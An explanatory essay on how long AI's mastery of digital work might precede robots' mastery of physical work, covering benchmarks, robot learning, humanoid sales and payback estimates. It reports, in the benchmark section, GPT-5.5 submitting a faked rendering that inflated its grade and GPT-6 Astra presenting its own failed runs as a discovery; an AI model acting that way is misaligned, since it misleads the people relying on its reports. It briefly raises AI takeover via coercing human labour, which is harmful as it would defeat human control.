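# The strategic consequences of a long gap between cognitive and physical automation

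## What the gap is and where it stood in late 2026

Artificial intelligence may become able to do most computer-based work years before robots can do most physical work. Economists, forecasters and AI safety researchers are interested in this gap because life during it could differ from both the present and a fully automated future. For example, accounting and programming might cost almost nothing while wiring a house still required an electrician. Nobody knows how long the gap would last. It could be long, or robots could become capable of most physical work soon after AI masters computer-based work.

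### Digital work, physical work and the cases in between

Digital work is work that a person can do entirely through a computer, from anywhere. Some writers call it remote or cognitive work. Physical work needs a body or a machine at a particular place. From here on, "the gap" means the time between AI becoming able to do most digital work at competitive cost and machines becoming able to do most physical work at competitive cost.

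Many jobs don't fall cleanly on one side of that line. Driving a port crane, for example, is physical work when the driver sits in the cab. It becomes digital work when the port puts cameras on the crane and moves the driver to a control desk in an office, even though the crane still lifts the same containers. The job changes category because somebody has paid for an actuator (any machine part that moves or acts on the world) that accepts commands over a network. People still have to secure the load and grease the cables. The driver also still judges distance and swing by eye, so the job may remain hard to automate even after it moves to a desk.

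A surgeon reads scans and plans operations on a screen, and an AI could in principle take over both, but the cutting is physical. Operating through a robotic console makes less of the job digital than the crane's control desk does, because a team at the table still has to position the patient, swap the instruments and step in when something bleeds. A laboratory technician's work is also split. Analysing results is digital, while pipetting is physical unless the laboratory has bought machines that take orders over the internet. Even then, somebody has to unpack the reagents and clear the jams.

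The line between cognitive and physical automation falls within jobs, and it moves whenever someone installs a machine that software can control. Tasks are therefore a better unit to count than jobs, and the choice of unit substantially affects estimates of how much work is digital.

The best-known estimate comes from *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (2020), by the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman. They assessed nearly 1,000 occupations in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what workers do. As proxies for whether a job could be done from home, they used survey answers, such as whether most people in an occupation worked outdoors every day or whether the average respondent used email less than once a month. They concluded that people could do 37% of American jobs entirely from home, and that those jobs paid about 46% of all wages.

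The research group Epoch AI later used the same database to predict what work AI agents with control of a computer might take over. It had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, label every task as remote or not, and checked a small random sample of the labels by hand. About 34% of tasks were labeled remote, but only 13% of occupations had all five of their most important tasks labeled remote, and only 18% had all of their top three. Epoch AI tentatively attributes the difference from Dingel and Neiman's result to lower standards in 2020, when people counted a video call with a doctor as a medical appointment because the alternative was no appointment at all.

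The task figures seem more useful for thinking about the gap. If AI took over every digital task, roughly two thirds of the tasks in the database would remain, and 87% of occupations would keep at least one core task that needs somebody present. But these figures don't measure shares of hours or pay, and both estimates describe American jobs as employers organise them now.

### Capability, cost and scale

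People who disagree about when machines will "automate" a task are often talking about different events. The first is when a machine can do the task at all (capability), the second is when it can do the task for no more than a person would charge (cost), and the third is when enough such machines exist to do a noticeable share of the work (scale). These events can be years apart, and digital and physical work can reach any one of them at very different times. The definition of the gap given above uses cost.

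Even in software, a model can be capable of a task but too expensive to use for it. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports Anthropic's own figures for Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, on a test of whether a code change is good enough to merge into a real project. At the "high" effort setting, the model cost an average of $6.72 a task. At the maximum setting, it cost $44.70 and scored worse than at the next setting down. Opus 5.5, a sibling model, is priced at half as much per unit of text but cost $12.82 a task to roughly match the $6.72 result, so list prices are a poor guide to the cost of finished work. The analysts Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, say that many tasks already cannot justify the price of Fable 5.2. Those tasks may have passed the capability date but not the cost date.

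Software and robots differ most in scale. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note, points out that a developer can run millions of copies of a powerful AI system as soon as training ends, whereas even a perfect humanoid robot would take years to reach production in the millions. If a company demonstrated a humanoid tomorrow that was as skilled as a plumber and cheaper to hire, the gap in plumbing would have closed on capability and cost, but nearly every burst pipe next winter would still need a human plumber. The gap could therefore last longer, possibly much longer, when measured by scale than when measured by cost.

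### Moravec's paradox

The usual reason for expecting a gap is Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who described it in *Mind Children* (1988). Perception and movement come easily to people but are hard for machines, while some of the reasoning that people find hard, like mathematics and formal logic, is comparatively easy for machines. This difference in difficulty is not enough to predict how many years will separate cognitive and physical automation.

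One attempt to get from the observation to a number shows how much depends on the assumptions. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, treats the paradox as a difference in price, paid in compute (the chips, and the processing they do, on which AI runs). Each kind of work has a cost: the amount of computation that replaces an hour of human labour. Machines can take over a kind of work once the world's compute, growing at a steady rate *g*, reaches that cost multiplied by the hours of labour involved. Bara's example gives both kinds of work the same number of hours, so subtracting the digital date from the physical date cancels the hours and the starting stock of compute, and leaves a short formula:

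gap in years = ln(physical cost ÷ digital cost) ÷ *g*

Bara assumes that an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computation as an hour of cognitive work, and that compute grows by about 22% a year (*g* = 0.2). On these assumptions, machines take over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after about 92, a gap of roughly 80 years. If compute tripled every year and the ratio stayed the same, the same formula would give a gap of about 15 years.

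Neither figure deserves much weight as a forecast. Bara calls the parameters rough estimates, and the example holds the cost of each task fixed forever. Forethought, by contrast, estimates that AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, and guesses that robot technology does so every one to four years. The example also places the whole difficulty of physical work in computation, with no hands, motors or factories anywhere in it. What survives is the logarithm. Under steady growth, even an enormous difference in difficulty turns into a finite wait, and the growth rate matters as much as the difficulty does. (Bara also considers physical tasks that no amount of compute can automate. For those the wait never ends.)

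### How far digital automation had come

The *Remote Labor Index* is the closest thing to a direct measurement of digital automation. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built it at the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. They bought past work from freelancers and filtered it down to 240 projects in fields such as architecture, game development, product design and data analysis. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and a professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the brief and the files and must complete the whole project. Three human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

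In October 2025, Manus, the best of six agents, scored 2.5%. Many failures were crude, such as corrupted files or an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

The Center for AI Safety published new scores in July 2026. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on them, lists Claude Fable 5 first at 16.1% and the runner-up at 8.3%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November, while Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

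Better models probably explain only part of that very steep climb over thirteen months. For the July round, the testers added a second AI agent that played a demanding client, opened the files, and sent faulty work back for another try. They also let Fable 5 spend up to $150 a project, compared with $50 for its rivals. That limit is close to the $200 median cost of having a human do the project, so some of those passes may be better evidence of capability than of competitive cost.

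The 41.3% figure also doesn't mean that AI could do that share of all digital work, because Mazeika and colleagues left out jobs that involve talking to the client, working in a team, or waiting to judge the results, as with search engine optimisation. Their projects cover 23 of the 64 categories on the freelance platform Upwork. They warn that an agent scoring 100% could still do worse than people on the work they excluded. Much ordinary office work is of this kind, with meetings, incomplete requests and colleagues who change their minds.

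The failures, the other 58.7%, also cost money, because a buyer who cannot tell good work from bad has to pay somebody to check all of it. The July update tested whether AI could do the checking, and 新智元 reports that automated graders overstated GPT-5.5's score almost threefold. In one case GPT-5.5 submitted a faked rendering, which someone discovered only by opening the 3D model and looking at the geometry. Until checking gets cheap, an agent that succeeds two times in five saves much less than two fifths of the labour.

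OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents finish research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports a rise from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

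OpenAI's researchers chose which tasks to hand over, and OpenAI cautions that those choices may have changed over time. With no change in the agents, the success rate would rise if researchers learned which tasks agents do well, and fall if they began to hand over harder ones. The sample also covers only one occupation at one firm, whose staff have close to ideal access to AI. The median researcher there used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, which few employers would pay to automate an office job. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI still describes humans as central to AI development.

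A test that Epoch AI ran on its own staff's jobs is probably the most telling evidence of what partial success looks like in an ordinary workplace. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models real tasks, such as designing a graphic or planning a research project, and graded the results as they would an employee's. The best two models met 65% of the requirements on average, but the work on every task would still have needed revision or been discarded. In one task, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its experimental runs returned no answer, then presented the failures as a discovery about the models it was testing. However, the testers had to drop another task, making basic charts, because AI now does it acceptably most of the time and Epoch has partly automated it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the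 exercise with newer models, and none of the six met the employee standard.

By the definition used here, the gap had not opened by December 2026. AI could do a fast-growing share of digital work, but not most of it at competitive cost. Its abilities were also uneven. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, but the same model failed more than half of a set of freelance jobs. On the one index that tracks whole projects, the best score rose from 16.1% to 41.3% between July and November. After another year at a similar pace, it would be reasonable to ask whether the gap had opened, which is a reason to work out its consequences beforehand.

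### Four questions

The gap raises four questions. The first is whether an economy with almost unlimited digital labour would boom or be held back by the remaining physical tasks, and how either outcome would affect wages. The second is whether a shortage of physical labour would slow AI itself, since AI runs on chips in data centres, and people dig the foundations, pull the cables and maintain the machines that print the chips.

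The takeover question is whether AI systems could gain lasting control over humanity while they still depended on human physical labour. Forethought notes that many routes to takeover run through AI control of new physical infrastructure, which suggests that a long gap would give humans more time. But an AI that is not yet self-sufficient, meaning it could not maintain and expand itself if all humans were gone, might still persuade, pay or coerce people to do the work. The last question is how a long gap would affect power among humans. Workers whose labour is needed can withhold it, so a long gap might preserve their leverage against governments and owners. It might also favour the countries that already have the factories and electricians over those that have the best models.

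## Why robots lag, and what the robotics data show

The gap can be long only if robots stay well behind AI that works on a screen. In late 2026 they were behind in most, but not all, kinds of work. Robots had welded car bodies for decades and drove taxis in more than ten American cities, but nobody sold one that could walk into an unfamiliar building and do the caretaker's job. Much of this lag comes from how robots learn.

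### How a robot learns a task

A traditional factory robot repeats movements that an engineer specified in advance, rather than learning them, and other machines deliver each part to exactly the same spot. This engineering can cost several times as much as the robot arm, so it pays off only when the arm will repeat the same motion a great many times. It doesn't pay off for packing customer orders, because the items vary from box to box.

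For work that varies, developers usually start with teleoperation. A person uses a headset or handheld controllers to guide the robot through the task repeatedly. A computer records the camera images, the robot's joint positions, and the operator's commands at each instant.

The next step is imitation learning, which trains a neural network to predict the operator's command at each instant from the recorded images and joint positions. The network serves as a policy π, a rule that turns observations into commands. In a simple version, training minimizes the sum of (π(*o*) − *a*)² across all the recordings, where *o* is what the robot observes at some instant and *a* is the operator's command. The robot can then run the policy without the operator.

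A well-known weakness of training robots to copy people is that good operators rarely fumble, so the recordings contain few examples of problems such as a mug about to slip. When the robot makes a small error, it lands in a situation slightly unlike anything in the recordings, where it is more likely to make another. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that if a policy errs on a fraction ε of steps in familiar situations, its total errors over a task of *T* steps can grow in proportion to ε*T*², rather than ε*T*. In that worst case, doubling the length of a task quadruples the errors. One remedy is to record people correcting the robot's mistakes.

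A network trained only to fold towels can only fold towels. To make robots more general, developers build vision-language-action models. They take a model already trained on images and text from the internet and train it further on robot recordings, until it can turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Because of the internet training, developers don't have to teach the robot what a sponge looks like. The company Physical Intelligence trained π0, an influential model of this type from 2024, on roughly 10,000 hours of recordings that covered 68 tasks and seven robot set-ups.

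Reinforcement learning usually comes last. The robot attempts the task by itself, a person or a program scores the attempt, and training makes the actions behind the good scores more likely. The robot can learn things that no operator showed it, such as how to recover from a bad grip or work faster. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence reported that practice on real robots had more than doubled the hourly output of a later model, π\*0.6, on some of its hardest tasks and cut its failure rate by about half. The robot made espresso for 13 hours in one run and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. The company ran these tests itself, on tasks it had specifically trained the robot to do.

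Some developers now also train the model to predict what the cameras will see next, hoping it will learn more physics. Counterpoint Research (2026), a market research firm, describes this combination as an emerging industry pattern and credits it with better results in changing surroundings. It is less clear whether it beats the older method in ordinary work. A blog post by AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, describes a trial of this question by the robotics company Telexistence. Telexistence already had vision-language-action models working in production, and it tested NVIDIA's DreamZero, a 14-billion-parameter model trained to predict in this way, on its own retail tasks.

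### Scarce data and unreliable simulators

Language models learned from text that people had already written for other reasons. No comparable store of data exists for physical action, because nobody had a reason to record the joint angles and grip forces involved in tasks such as tightening a bolt. The roboticist Ken Goldberg estimated in 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read what a large language model trains on. The 10,000 hours of data used to train π0 amount to a little over one year. The comparison is loose because an hour of reading isn't equivalent to an hour of moving a robot arm, but robots would still be very short of data even if each hour of movement counted as a thousand hours of reading.

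Money can fix some of the data shortage. A thousand operators who each recorded 2,000 hours a year would produce 2 million hours, 200 times the amount used to train π0. Companies are already paying for this. Counterpoint Research lists producing training data as one of the main uses of new humanoid robots in 2026, and it reports that unstaffed pharmacies have become important places to collect it. But variety is harder to buy than hours. Another thousand hours of towel folding in the same room would teach a robot little about working in a different room, and even less about plumbing.

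Developers can train robots in simulation instead of on hardware, since a computer can run thousands of virtual robots at once and none of them breaks. This works well for walking. Developers randomly vary the simulated robot's weight and the slipperiness of the floor, and a policy that handles all the variations often works on a real floor too. This is partly why humanoids can dance and run.

Manipulating objects is harder to simulate than walking. A few simple equations describe an object's path through the air, but when it touches something, the forces change within milliseconds and depend on friction, tiny details of shape, and how much each surface gives. A simulated key that sits half a millimetre off may slide into the lock when the real one would jam. Cloth, cable and food are harder still, because they can bend in endlessly many ways that the simulator has to track. A robot that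 practises in a simulator with slightly wrong contact physics can learn skills that exploit the errors and are useless outside the simulator.

### The argument over touch

Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks more data like today's won't be enough to teach robots dexterity. In his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he notes that the skin of the human hand contains about 17,000 mechanoreceptors, nerve endings that respond to pressure, stretch and vibration. People rely on these signals constantly when they handle things. But humanoid companies mostly train their robots on video and teleoperation, which capture almost none of this information, and a network can't learn from a signal that is missing from its data. Brooks adds that AI mastered speech and images only after engineers had spent decades working out how to capture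 sound and light in a useful form, and that there is no similar tradition for touch.

The usual reply is that robot hands are poor but that this doesn't matter much. People whose fingertips are numb from anaesthetic grip too hard and fumble, but they can still lift a full glass without spilling it. Some people who have lost an arm farm, weld and work in construction using a split hook, which has two rigid fingers worked by a cable. A machine can also have a screwdriver or a welding torch bolted straight onto its arm, and a factory can redesign its parts so that they click together. On this view, crude grippers are enough for most tasks, and only a small group need better hands, such as threading floppy cables or finding a connector behind a panel by feel.

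The main question is whether economically important tasks need human-like touch, and the examples of numb fingers and hooks only partly support the reply. They show that a good enough brain can make up for a bad hand, but robots in 2026 had bad hands without such a brain. The hook also provides some feeling, since its user senses part of the grip through the tension in the cable. The examples are also about capability, whereas the gap as defined earlier is about cost. Someone with numb fingers can finish a task but takes longer, which costs an employer who pays by the hour more.

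Amazon's experience partly supports both sides. In May 2025 the company introduced Vulcan, a warehouse robot with force sensors, and said it could handle about 75% of the types of items in stock at speeds comparable to those of human staff. Vulcan has far fewer sensors than the 17,000 touch receptors in a human hand, which suggests that limited touch sensing can be enough to handle many items in a suitable setting. But people still have to handle the other quarter of the item types, and a warehouse that stores goods in standard fabric bins is easier for a robot to work in than most places.

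### Slow control, short batteries and frequent repairs

Large AI models take time to compute each movement, which makes robots slow to react. If a glass slips and the model takes a tenth of a second to respond, the glass falls about five centimetres in that time. One workaround is for the model to issue a batch of movements at once, which the robot then carries out partly without new sensor data. Another is to split the job between two networks. In Helix, a system that the robot maker Figure described in 2025, a large network interprets the scene and the instruction seven to nine times a second, and a much smaller one adjusts the robot's joints 200 times a second. The small network reacts quickly but is worse at interpreting the situation. Faster chips directly reduce the delay, so control speed is probably the easiest cause of the lag to fix.

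Robots' endurance gets less attention than their dexterity, but the journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks it may matter just as much. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, he and Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR debate what holds robots back. Lee imagines a prototype that runs for an hour or two on a charge and needs repair after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. The figures are only illustrative.

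Batteries seem to be the smaller part of that complaint. In 2025 the Chinese company UBTECH showed a humanoid that swaps its own battery in about three minutes, and a robot that stays at a workbench can plug into the wall. Short battery life matters more on farms and building sites, where the robot has to roam and lift heavy things far from a socket.

Reliability is much harder to work around. Suppose a robot picks up one object every ten seconds and succeeds 99% of the time. It will fail about once every 17 minutes, so somebody has to stay nearby. At 99.99%, it will fail about once every 28 hours, and one person could look after many robots. A short video of either robot would look the same. Longer tasks fail more often, because every step has to succeed. A task of 20 steps, each with a 99% chance of success, succeeds only 82% of the time.

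The cost of a robot's labour also depends on how long the machine lasts. If *P* is the robot's price, *H* the hours it works before it wears out, and *s* its speed compared with a person's, then the hardware costs *P* ÷ (*H* × *s*) for each hour of human work replaced. For a $30,000 robot that works at half human speed, that is $10 if it lasts 6,000 hours, or about three years of single shifts. If it lasts 600 hours, the hardware costs $100 per human hour, and few factory workers anywhere earn that much. Repairs, electricity and supervision add to this cost. These lifetimes are invented, but the calculation suggests that the purchase price of humanoids is no longer the main obstacle and that durability could be.

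Lee's example is Starship, which makes small wheeled delivery robots that drive along pavements at four miles an hour. They already worked well when Lee saw them at an American university six years before the debate, and they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has since grown a great deal, but the robots are still not everywhere. Lee isn't sure why, but suspects a mixture of reliability engineering, human labour for maintenance and thin profit margins. This is one anecdote about one company, but the technology needed no breakthrough, so it is hard to blame the slow spread on poor robot hands or poor AI.

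### Demonstrations and steady work

Lists of things that robots can't do often go out of date. In 2025 Benjie Holson, a roboticist who spent eight years at Google's Everyday Robots project, posted a set of everyday challenges called the "Humanoid Olympic Games". They included getting through a self-closing door, dealing with inside-out laundry, using a key on a keyring, peeling an orange and washing a greasy pan. Holson judged that robots at the time could not do them. Within a few months Physical Intelligence had demonstrated most of them, using ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Holson then posted a harder set, which remained undone in 2026.

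This is fairly strong evidence against the more sweeping versions of Brooks's argument, because several of the events look like tests of touch and the robots had almost no sense of touch. It is much weaker evidence that robots will soon take over the work. A demonstration shows that a robot can do a task at least once, usually after practicing it, but a household or factory needs the robot to do it just as well on the thousandth attempt.

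Cotra and Lee disagree about whether robots are limited more by their software or their hardware. Cotra leans towards software, as with self-driving cars, whose wheels and engines were good enough long before the software could drive them. If Cotra is right, better AI could suddenly make many existing robots useful. Lee doubts that the hardware is good enough, in which case each improvement needs new hardware, new factories and years of testing.

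Teleoperation offers a rough test of how much a robot's body limits it, because a human controls the movements. In October 2025, Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* tried out NEO, a household humanoid from the company 1X, while a remote operator in a headset controlled it. The robot took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. The body could do the task, but it took many times longer than a person would. It is unclear how much of the slowness was due to the body, because the operator couldn't feel anything through the controls, and people are clumsy at first when they control any machine through a headset.

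There is little data on how well humanoids perform in factories. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, cites an assessment that humanoids in Chinese factories are still "only half as efficient as humans". By the formula above, half speed by itself doubles the hardware cost of each hour of human work replaced. A slow robot can make up for some of this by working nights, provided it doesn't need a technician present.

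### Where the humanoids went

Sales of humanoid robots grew very quickly in 2026. Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites Counterpoint Research's count of more than 16,000 robots in the third quarter, which brought the total for the first nine months above 38,000. That is more than double the highest common estimate for all of 2025, which is 18,000, from the research firm IDC (2026). The lowest, from the research firm Omdia, is just over 13,000 (Fortune, 2026).

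Few of these robots do ordinary physical work. According to Counterpoint Research, companies shipped a little over 22,000 in the first half of 2026, and more than 60% went to entertainment, performance, research and data production. About 19% went to service and guidance (such as greeting visitors), 13% to manufacturing and 5% to logistics. That comes to roughly 2,900 humanoids for factories and 1,100 for warehouses worldwide in six months. If all 4,000 worked at half the efficiency of people, they would replace about 2,000 workers on a single shift, fewer than one large car plant can employ.

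Other counts for the same six months differ considerably:

- Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100, according to TechNode (2026).
- IDC counted nearly 25,000, at an average price just under $30,000, as Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, reports.
- A Chinese industry alliance claimed more than 30,000 from Chinese makers alone, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026).

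The firms' disagreement about how the robots are used matters more than their disagreement about totals. IDC estimates that labs, classrooms, exhibition stages and government data centres took about 69% of shipments, which leaves some 7,700 robots for all other uses. That is close to Counterpoint Research's combined figure of about 8,100 for service, manufacturing and logistics. But Smart Analytics Global puts industrial and commercial uses above 70%, or more than 13,000 robots, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*.

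The most likely explanation is that "commercial" covers many uses. Counterpoint Research notes that one popular model from AGIBOT, the largest maker, sells widely to Chinese firms that rent robots out for shows, which is arguably a commercial use. Whichever count is right, humanoids are moving out of the laboratory. IDC's 69% was down from 83.8% a year earlier, and the growth in the third quarter came mostly from parks, shops and other public places. So far, humanoids are going mainly to places where they meet customers and where dropping an object does little harm.

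Announced production plans are a poor guide to actual shipments. Tesla planned to build about 10,000 of its Optimus humanoids in 2025, but by Omdia's count it shipped a few hundred at most that year. Tesla has since talked of converting a car production line to make a million a year. Chinese companies have come much closer to delivering at scale, and they shipped the great majority of the humanoids in every count above.

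### Robots that don't look like people

Humanoids attract most of the attention but make up a very small part of physical automation, so measuring the lag by humanoids alone overstates it. MERICS reports that China produced 12,800 humanoids and 556,000 industrial robots in 2025, or about 43 industrial robots for every humanoid. Most of these industrial robots are fixed machines built for a single job such as assembly, inspection or sorting. According to the International Federation of Robotics, about 4.7 million industrial robots were in use worldwide in 2024.

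There is a good economic reason for the imbalance. Lee points out that a simpler robot can often do 90% of a task more cheaply and with fewer breakdowns than a humanoid, as long as a person sets the box of parts down next to it. This weakens the case for buying a humanoid, and a great deal of physical work could end up mostly automated but still unable to run without people.

Amazon's warehouses are the largest example. Automated Warehouse's *Amazon deploys 1 millionth robot, launches new AI foundation model* reports that the company reached a million robots in mid-2025. Most of them move goods across flat floors, while people do much of the picking and packing. The robots also create work. One of Amazon's newer centres needs 30% more staff in reliability, maintenance and engineering. These technicians must reach into stalled machines and work out what is wrong, which is about the hardest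 physical work to automate.

Even Amazon, with its money and its own test sites, can't always tell which robots will last. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon’s latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025) presented Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several robotic arms, in October 2025. By late February 2026, about four months later, an update to the announcement stated that Amazon no longer used Blue Jay in its operations, although it would keep using the underlying technology in other projects.

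Robotaxis are probably the best example of a robot that does a whole job in public, among people who don't follow instructions. Waymo's cars have driven hundreds of millions of kilometres. But they had large advantages over a robot plumber. Driving requires almost no handling of objects, a car carries its own power supply, and the controls are a wheel and two pedals. Developing them still took a very long time. Lee recalls that Waymo's software handled 99% of situations correctly about ten years ago, and that nobody could predict how long the remaining fraction of a percent would take. Even after the cars worked, Waymo had to map each new city and adapt its software before opening there.

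## How the gap could close, and how long that might take

Waymo has to map each new city because its software can't drive in an unfamiliar place the way a visitor in a hire car can. Smarter AI might make the mapping unnecessary. The main argument for a short gap is the same reasoning applied to almost every machine. On this view, robots lag because nothing intelligent controls them, and AI that has mastered digital work will soon be able to control them.

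### AI at the controls

Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, makes this case in the most detail in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means an AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. Remote jobs include mechanical engineering and animation, so doing all of them takes spatial reasoning, physical prediction, real-time control and the ability to learn on the job. A person with those skills can usually operate an unfamiliar machine passably within hours and proficiently within months.

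Operators have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later began using them to build structures under the sea and perform surgery. Binder takes this as evidence that machines can do skilled physical work when something competent controls them. Such machines are rare because each one needs a skilled operator, so they make sense only where that person can't go. If AI could operate them, companies would have a reason to build many more.

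Part of this argument is true by definition. Steering a machine from a desk is digital work, as the port crane driver's job became when it moved to an office, so an AI that could do all digital work could drive anything a person can drive remotely. It is less clear how soon such an AI would follow one that can do most digital work, or how much physical work remotely driven machines can do.

### Which tasks need hands

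Arguments about robots often turn on nurses, waiters and babysitters. Binder looks instead at an economy that mainly builds more machines, power plants and factories, because those are the only jobs robots must do in order to multiply. Using US government data on what each industry buys, Binder replaced the workers with robots and chips, worked out which industries would dominate, and split their occupations into tasks with the O*NET database. Weighted by the number of people who do them, the tasks fall into four groups:

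- A little over half need no body. A remote worker could do them, like the routine paperwork of running a plant, or they would be unnecessary.
- About 6% consist of operating a machine such as a truck or crane. An AI would need sensors and a link to the controls.
- About 8% are perception, such as reading a gauge or inspecting a part.
- About 33% need movement and manual dexterity.

Epoch AI found that, across all American occupations, people could do only 34% of tasks remotely. The two results are compatible because Binder's economy has hardly any shops, restaurants or hospitals, and because the larger figure includes tasks that would disappear.

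About half of the hands-on work is in factories, where engineers can design the parts, tools and building to suit the machines. Another 32% is outdoors, for example on building sites. The remaining 18% is installation, maintenance and repair, which comes to about 6% of all the labour in this economy.

That 6% would probably be the hardest to automate, because breakdowns vary and technicians often have to reach into cramped spaces and work by feel. In factories, it is also hard to automate the assembly of wire harnesses, the bundles of cable that run through cars and other equipment. Machines can cut, strip, crimp and tape the wires, but no machine can route a whole harness from end to end, because the cables flop unpredictably and nearly every variant is different.

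Binder expects designers to eliminate much of this work instead of teaching robots to do it. Airlines and data centres already pull out a failed module and repair it on a bench. New plants could use self-aligning connectors, so nobody has to feel for the socket. Binder guesses that if AGI existed today, a few per cent of the tasks would still be impossible to automate, and a larger share would be awkward to automate because existing workplaces are designed for human hands.

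The task shares are better supported than the guess because they rest on government data and a classification that others could repeat. But Binder did not check each construction task to see whether a machine had ever done it, and the claim that ordinary engineering could supply the missing machines is a judgement.

### When AI is uneven

Binder's argument starts from an AI that can do all digital work, but the gap opens when AI can do most of it at competitive cost. This difference could matter a great deal, because the digital tasks AI masters last may be the ones closest to robotics. AI has improved fastest at tasks like programming and mathematics, where examples are plentiful and a computer can check the answer, and controlling a gripper has neither advantage. Hardly anyone is paid to steer robots remotely, so an AI could do nearly all the digital work that employers pay for and still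 be bad at controlling robots.

The AI of late 2026 was uneven in about this way, strong at formal proofs and much weaker at ordinary freelance projects. Binder accepts that an AI could in principle master paperwork and programming without learning to operate machines, but thinks this is unlikely. Methods developed for language and images have worked surprisingly well on robots, which supports Binder's view. However, the large models with the best judgement are still too slow to control fingers directly, which counts against it.

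An uneven AI could still shorten the gap by doing robotics research. It could build better simulators, for instance, since that work is largely programming and physics, in which AI is already strong. According to Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026), the speed of progress will depend on high-quality training data and on how well developers combine large models with simulation and an understanding of the physical world. AI could help a great deal with the simulation but less with the data, because someone still has to record robots in real rooms in real time.

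AI might also avoid the problem of dexterity. AI Prospects' *Toward deep automation* argues that mass production depends on long chains of simple machines, each of which repeats one motion, and that humanoids are a poor fit for it. Suppose making a product takes 1,000 motions. If a single-motion device costs a hundredth as much as a general-purpose robot and works ten times as fast, a chain of 1,000 such devices produces 1,000 times as much per dollar as robots would. Such chains are rare outside mass production because the specialized devices are expensive to design and build, but AI could do the design work cheaply because it is digital.

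The cost and speed in that example are illustrative, but the reasoning holds for anything that factories make in huge numbers. Long chains of devices help less with roofs, trenches and repairs, and they also create repair work. If each of the 1,000 devices jams once in a million cycles, the line stops about once every thousand products, and a person or a robot with hands has to clear the jam.

### When a robot pays for itself

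If robots can do the work, how fast they spread depends on how quickly they pay for themselves. Binder imagines a $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces labour costing $30 an hour. It would earn back its price in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

A worse robot takes much longer to pay for itself. At 30% of human speed and with 50% uptime, it replaces only 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 hours of human labour per calendar hour. It would then take about 6,700 hours, or 40 weeks, to pay back its price, not counting repairs, electricity and supervision. Most companies would still be very happy with a 40-week payback, provided that the machine lasted. This one has to run for about 3,300 of those hours to break even, so if it wore out after running for 600, the buyer would lose most of the money. Wages matter just as much. Where labour costs $6 an hour instead of $30, the 40 weeks become nearly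 four years.

In a research note for Forethought, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar move from payback to growth. They examine an "industrial explosion", meaning rapidly compounding growth in physical production once machines can build more machines without human labour. They measure its speed by how long the stock of robots takes to double. They estimate this doubling time in two ways, both of which assume today's physical technology with abundant AI to control it.

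One estimate assumes that a humanoid robot costs $100,000 and that an American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. The robot would do three times as much as the worker because it runs day and night, and double that because AI would direct it to work as well as the best humans. Its work would then be worth $240,000 a year, enough to buy another robot in about five months.

However, the $100,000 price assumes that the factory already exists. The number of robots can keep doubling only if the number of factories does too, and a factory built in weeks would cost far more than one built in a year or two. Davidson and Hadshar therefore raise the doubling time to between one and two years. They then lower it to about a year or less, because AI would also replace the human office work that goes into making a robot. The calculation also holds wages at $40,000. The first robots might earn that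 much, but later ones would compete with millions of others for the same work.

Davidson and Hadshar put more weight on the other estimate, which compares what factories produce with what they are worth. American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022, using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (The note has "billions" by mistake, which doesn't affect the ratio.) If all of that value consisted of new factories and machines, the stock would double in 5.4 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years. Davidson and Hadshar think superhuman management could make the process two to four times faster, which again gives a doubling time of about a year or less.

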